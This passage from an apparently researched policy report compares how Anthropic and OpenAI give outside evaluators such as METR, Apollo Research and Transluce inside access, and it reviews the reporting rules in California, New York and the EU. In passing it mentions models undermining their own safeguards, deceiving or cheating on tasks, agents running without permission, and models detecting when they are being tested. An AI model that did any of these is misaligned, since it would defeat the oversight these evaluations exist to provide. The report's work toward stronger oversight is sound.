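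An assessor inside the company might limit the developer's choice of which subgroups to report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access, including company hardware and desks, to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. It sorts outside evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what they see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they see more and don't need approval. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and can also watch training and safeguards from the inside.

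Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's analysis, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two agreed on beforehand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to say publicly how much access it actually got.

A developer can redact much of the evidence in an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, which they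 wouldn't know about a subgroup omitted from a system card, but they can't evaluate it themselves.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas for them to work on that month, along with seven principles, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

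Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce has a shorter project. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (tests of whether a model deceives people or cheats at its tasks, for example). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. The terms differ in ways that matter to a reader:

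| | Who sets the scope | What the company may remove | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | The access it actually had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed in advance: four claims about subversion | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
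| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Intellectual property and other non-public information | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement of a second METR project at the company. The project covers one training run, the largest of its kind so far, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

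In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessments are very narrow in scope, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

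None of these projects sets out to compare one company's models with another's, and an assessor may have reasons not to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. It says METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Any company could have withdrawn, for instance because it disliked its results, without the public finding out.

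Paying evaluators raises a similar problem. Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially, but no pooled or government fund exists to pay them, so according to 春夏冬 it pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

To check the choices discussed in this report, an inside assessor would benefit most from seeing the full list of tests that a developer ran. Transluce will have access to a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, which is a start. With the full list, an assessor could check a random sample instead of repeating every test. If a developer ran 200 tests and misreported or hid ten of them, an assessor who checked 20 at random would find at least one of the ten about 66% of the time, and one who checked 40 would do so about 90% of the time.

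### What the rules require

Current rules mostly require developers to report results, but not in a form that allows comparison. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer carries out these assessments under a framework it writes itself. Two developers can therefore both obey the law while using different prompts, judges and categories, and readers can't tell from their figures which model is safer.

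The Act restricts some of these choices. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the original for five years. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. A table might break that rule if it left out the one category in which a model helped with biological weapons, but not if it left out only bias or privacy, because the Act defines catastrophic risk by mass casualties or damage of more than $1 billion. Federal consumer law also bans advertising that misleads by omission, whatever the subject. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

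The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to officials. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the developer from showing only its best responses, but five examples are far too few to check a reported rate. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

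One provision of the code lets a developer skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark of dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. Because each benchmark is compared separately, the developer can't adjust weights or use a good average to make up for one bad result. However, the developer still has a say in which benchmarks are relevant.

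In the United States, federal guidance on testing is voluntary. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. If developers followed common practices at all three stages, their figures would be easier to compare. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves some details of testing agents, including the design of the software around the model, to other guides. That software can matter as much as the choice of prompts. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports.

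Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what inside assessors may see or how they should report it. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

A duty to report comparably would look more like the fuel-economy rules for cars. An American carmaker can't choose which roads to use for the figure on the window sticker, because the government prescribes the driving cycle and the formula that combines city and highway mileage. The formula suits some drivers better than others, but it is the same for every car. Fixed tests can be gamed, however. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and AI models can often detect when they are being tested. A regulator could keep the categories and weights fixed and public while keeping the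 prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but it would have to pay for new prompts each time and retest older models on them.
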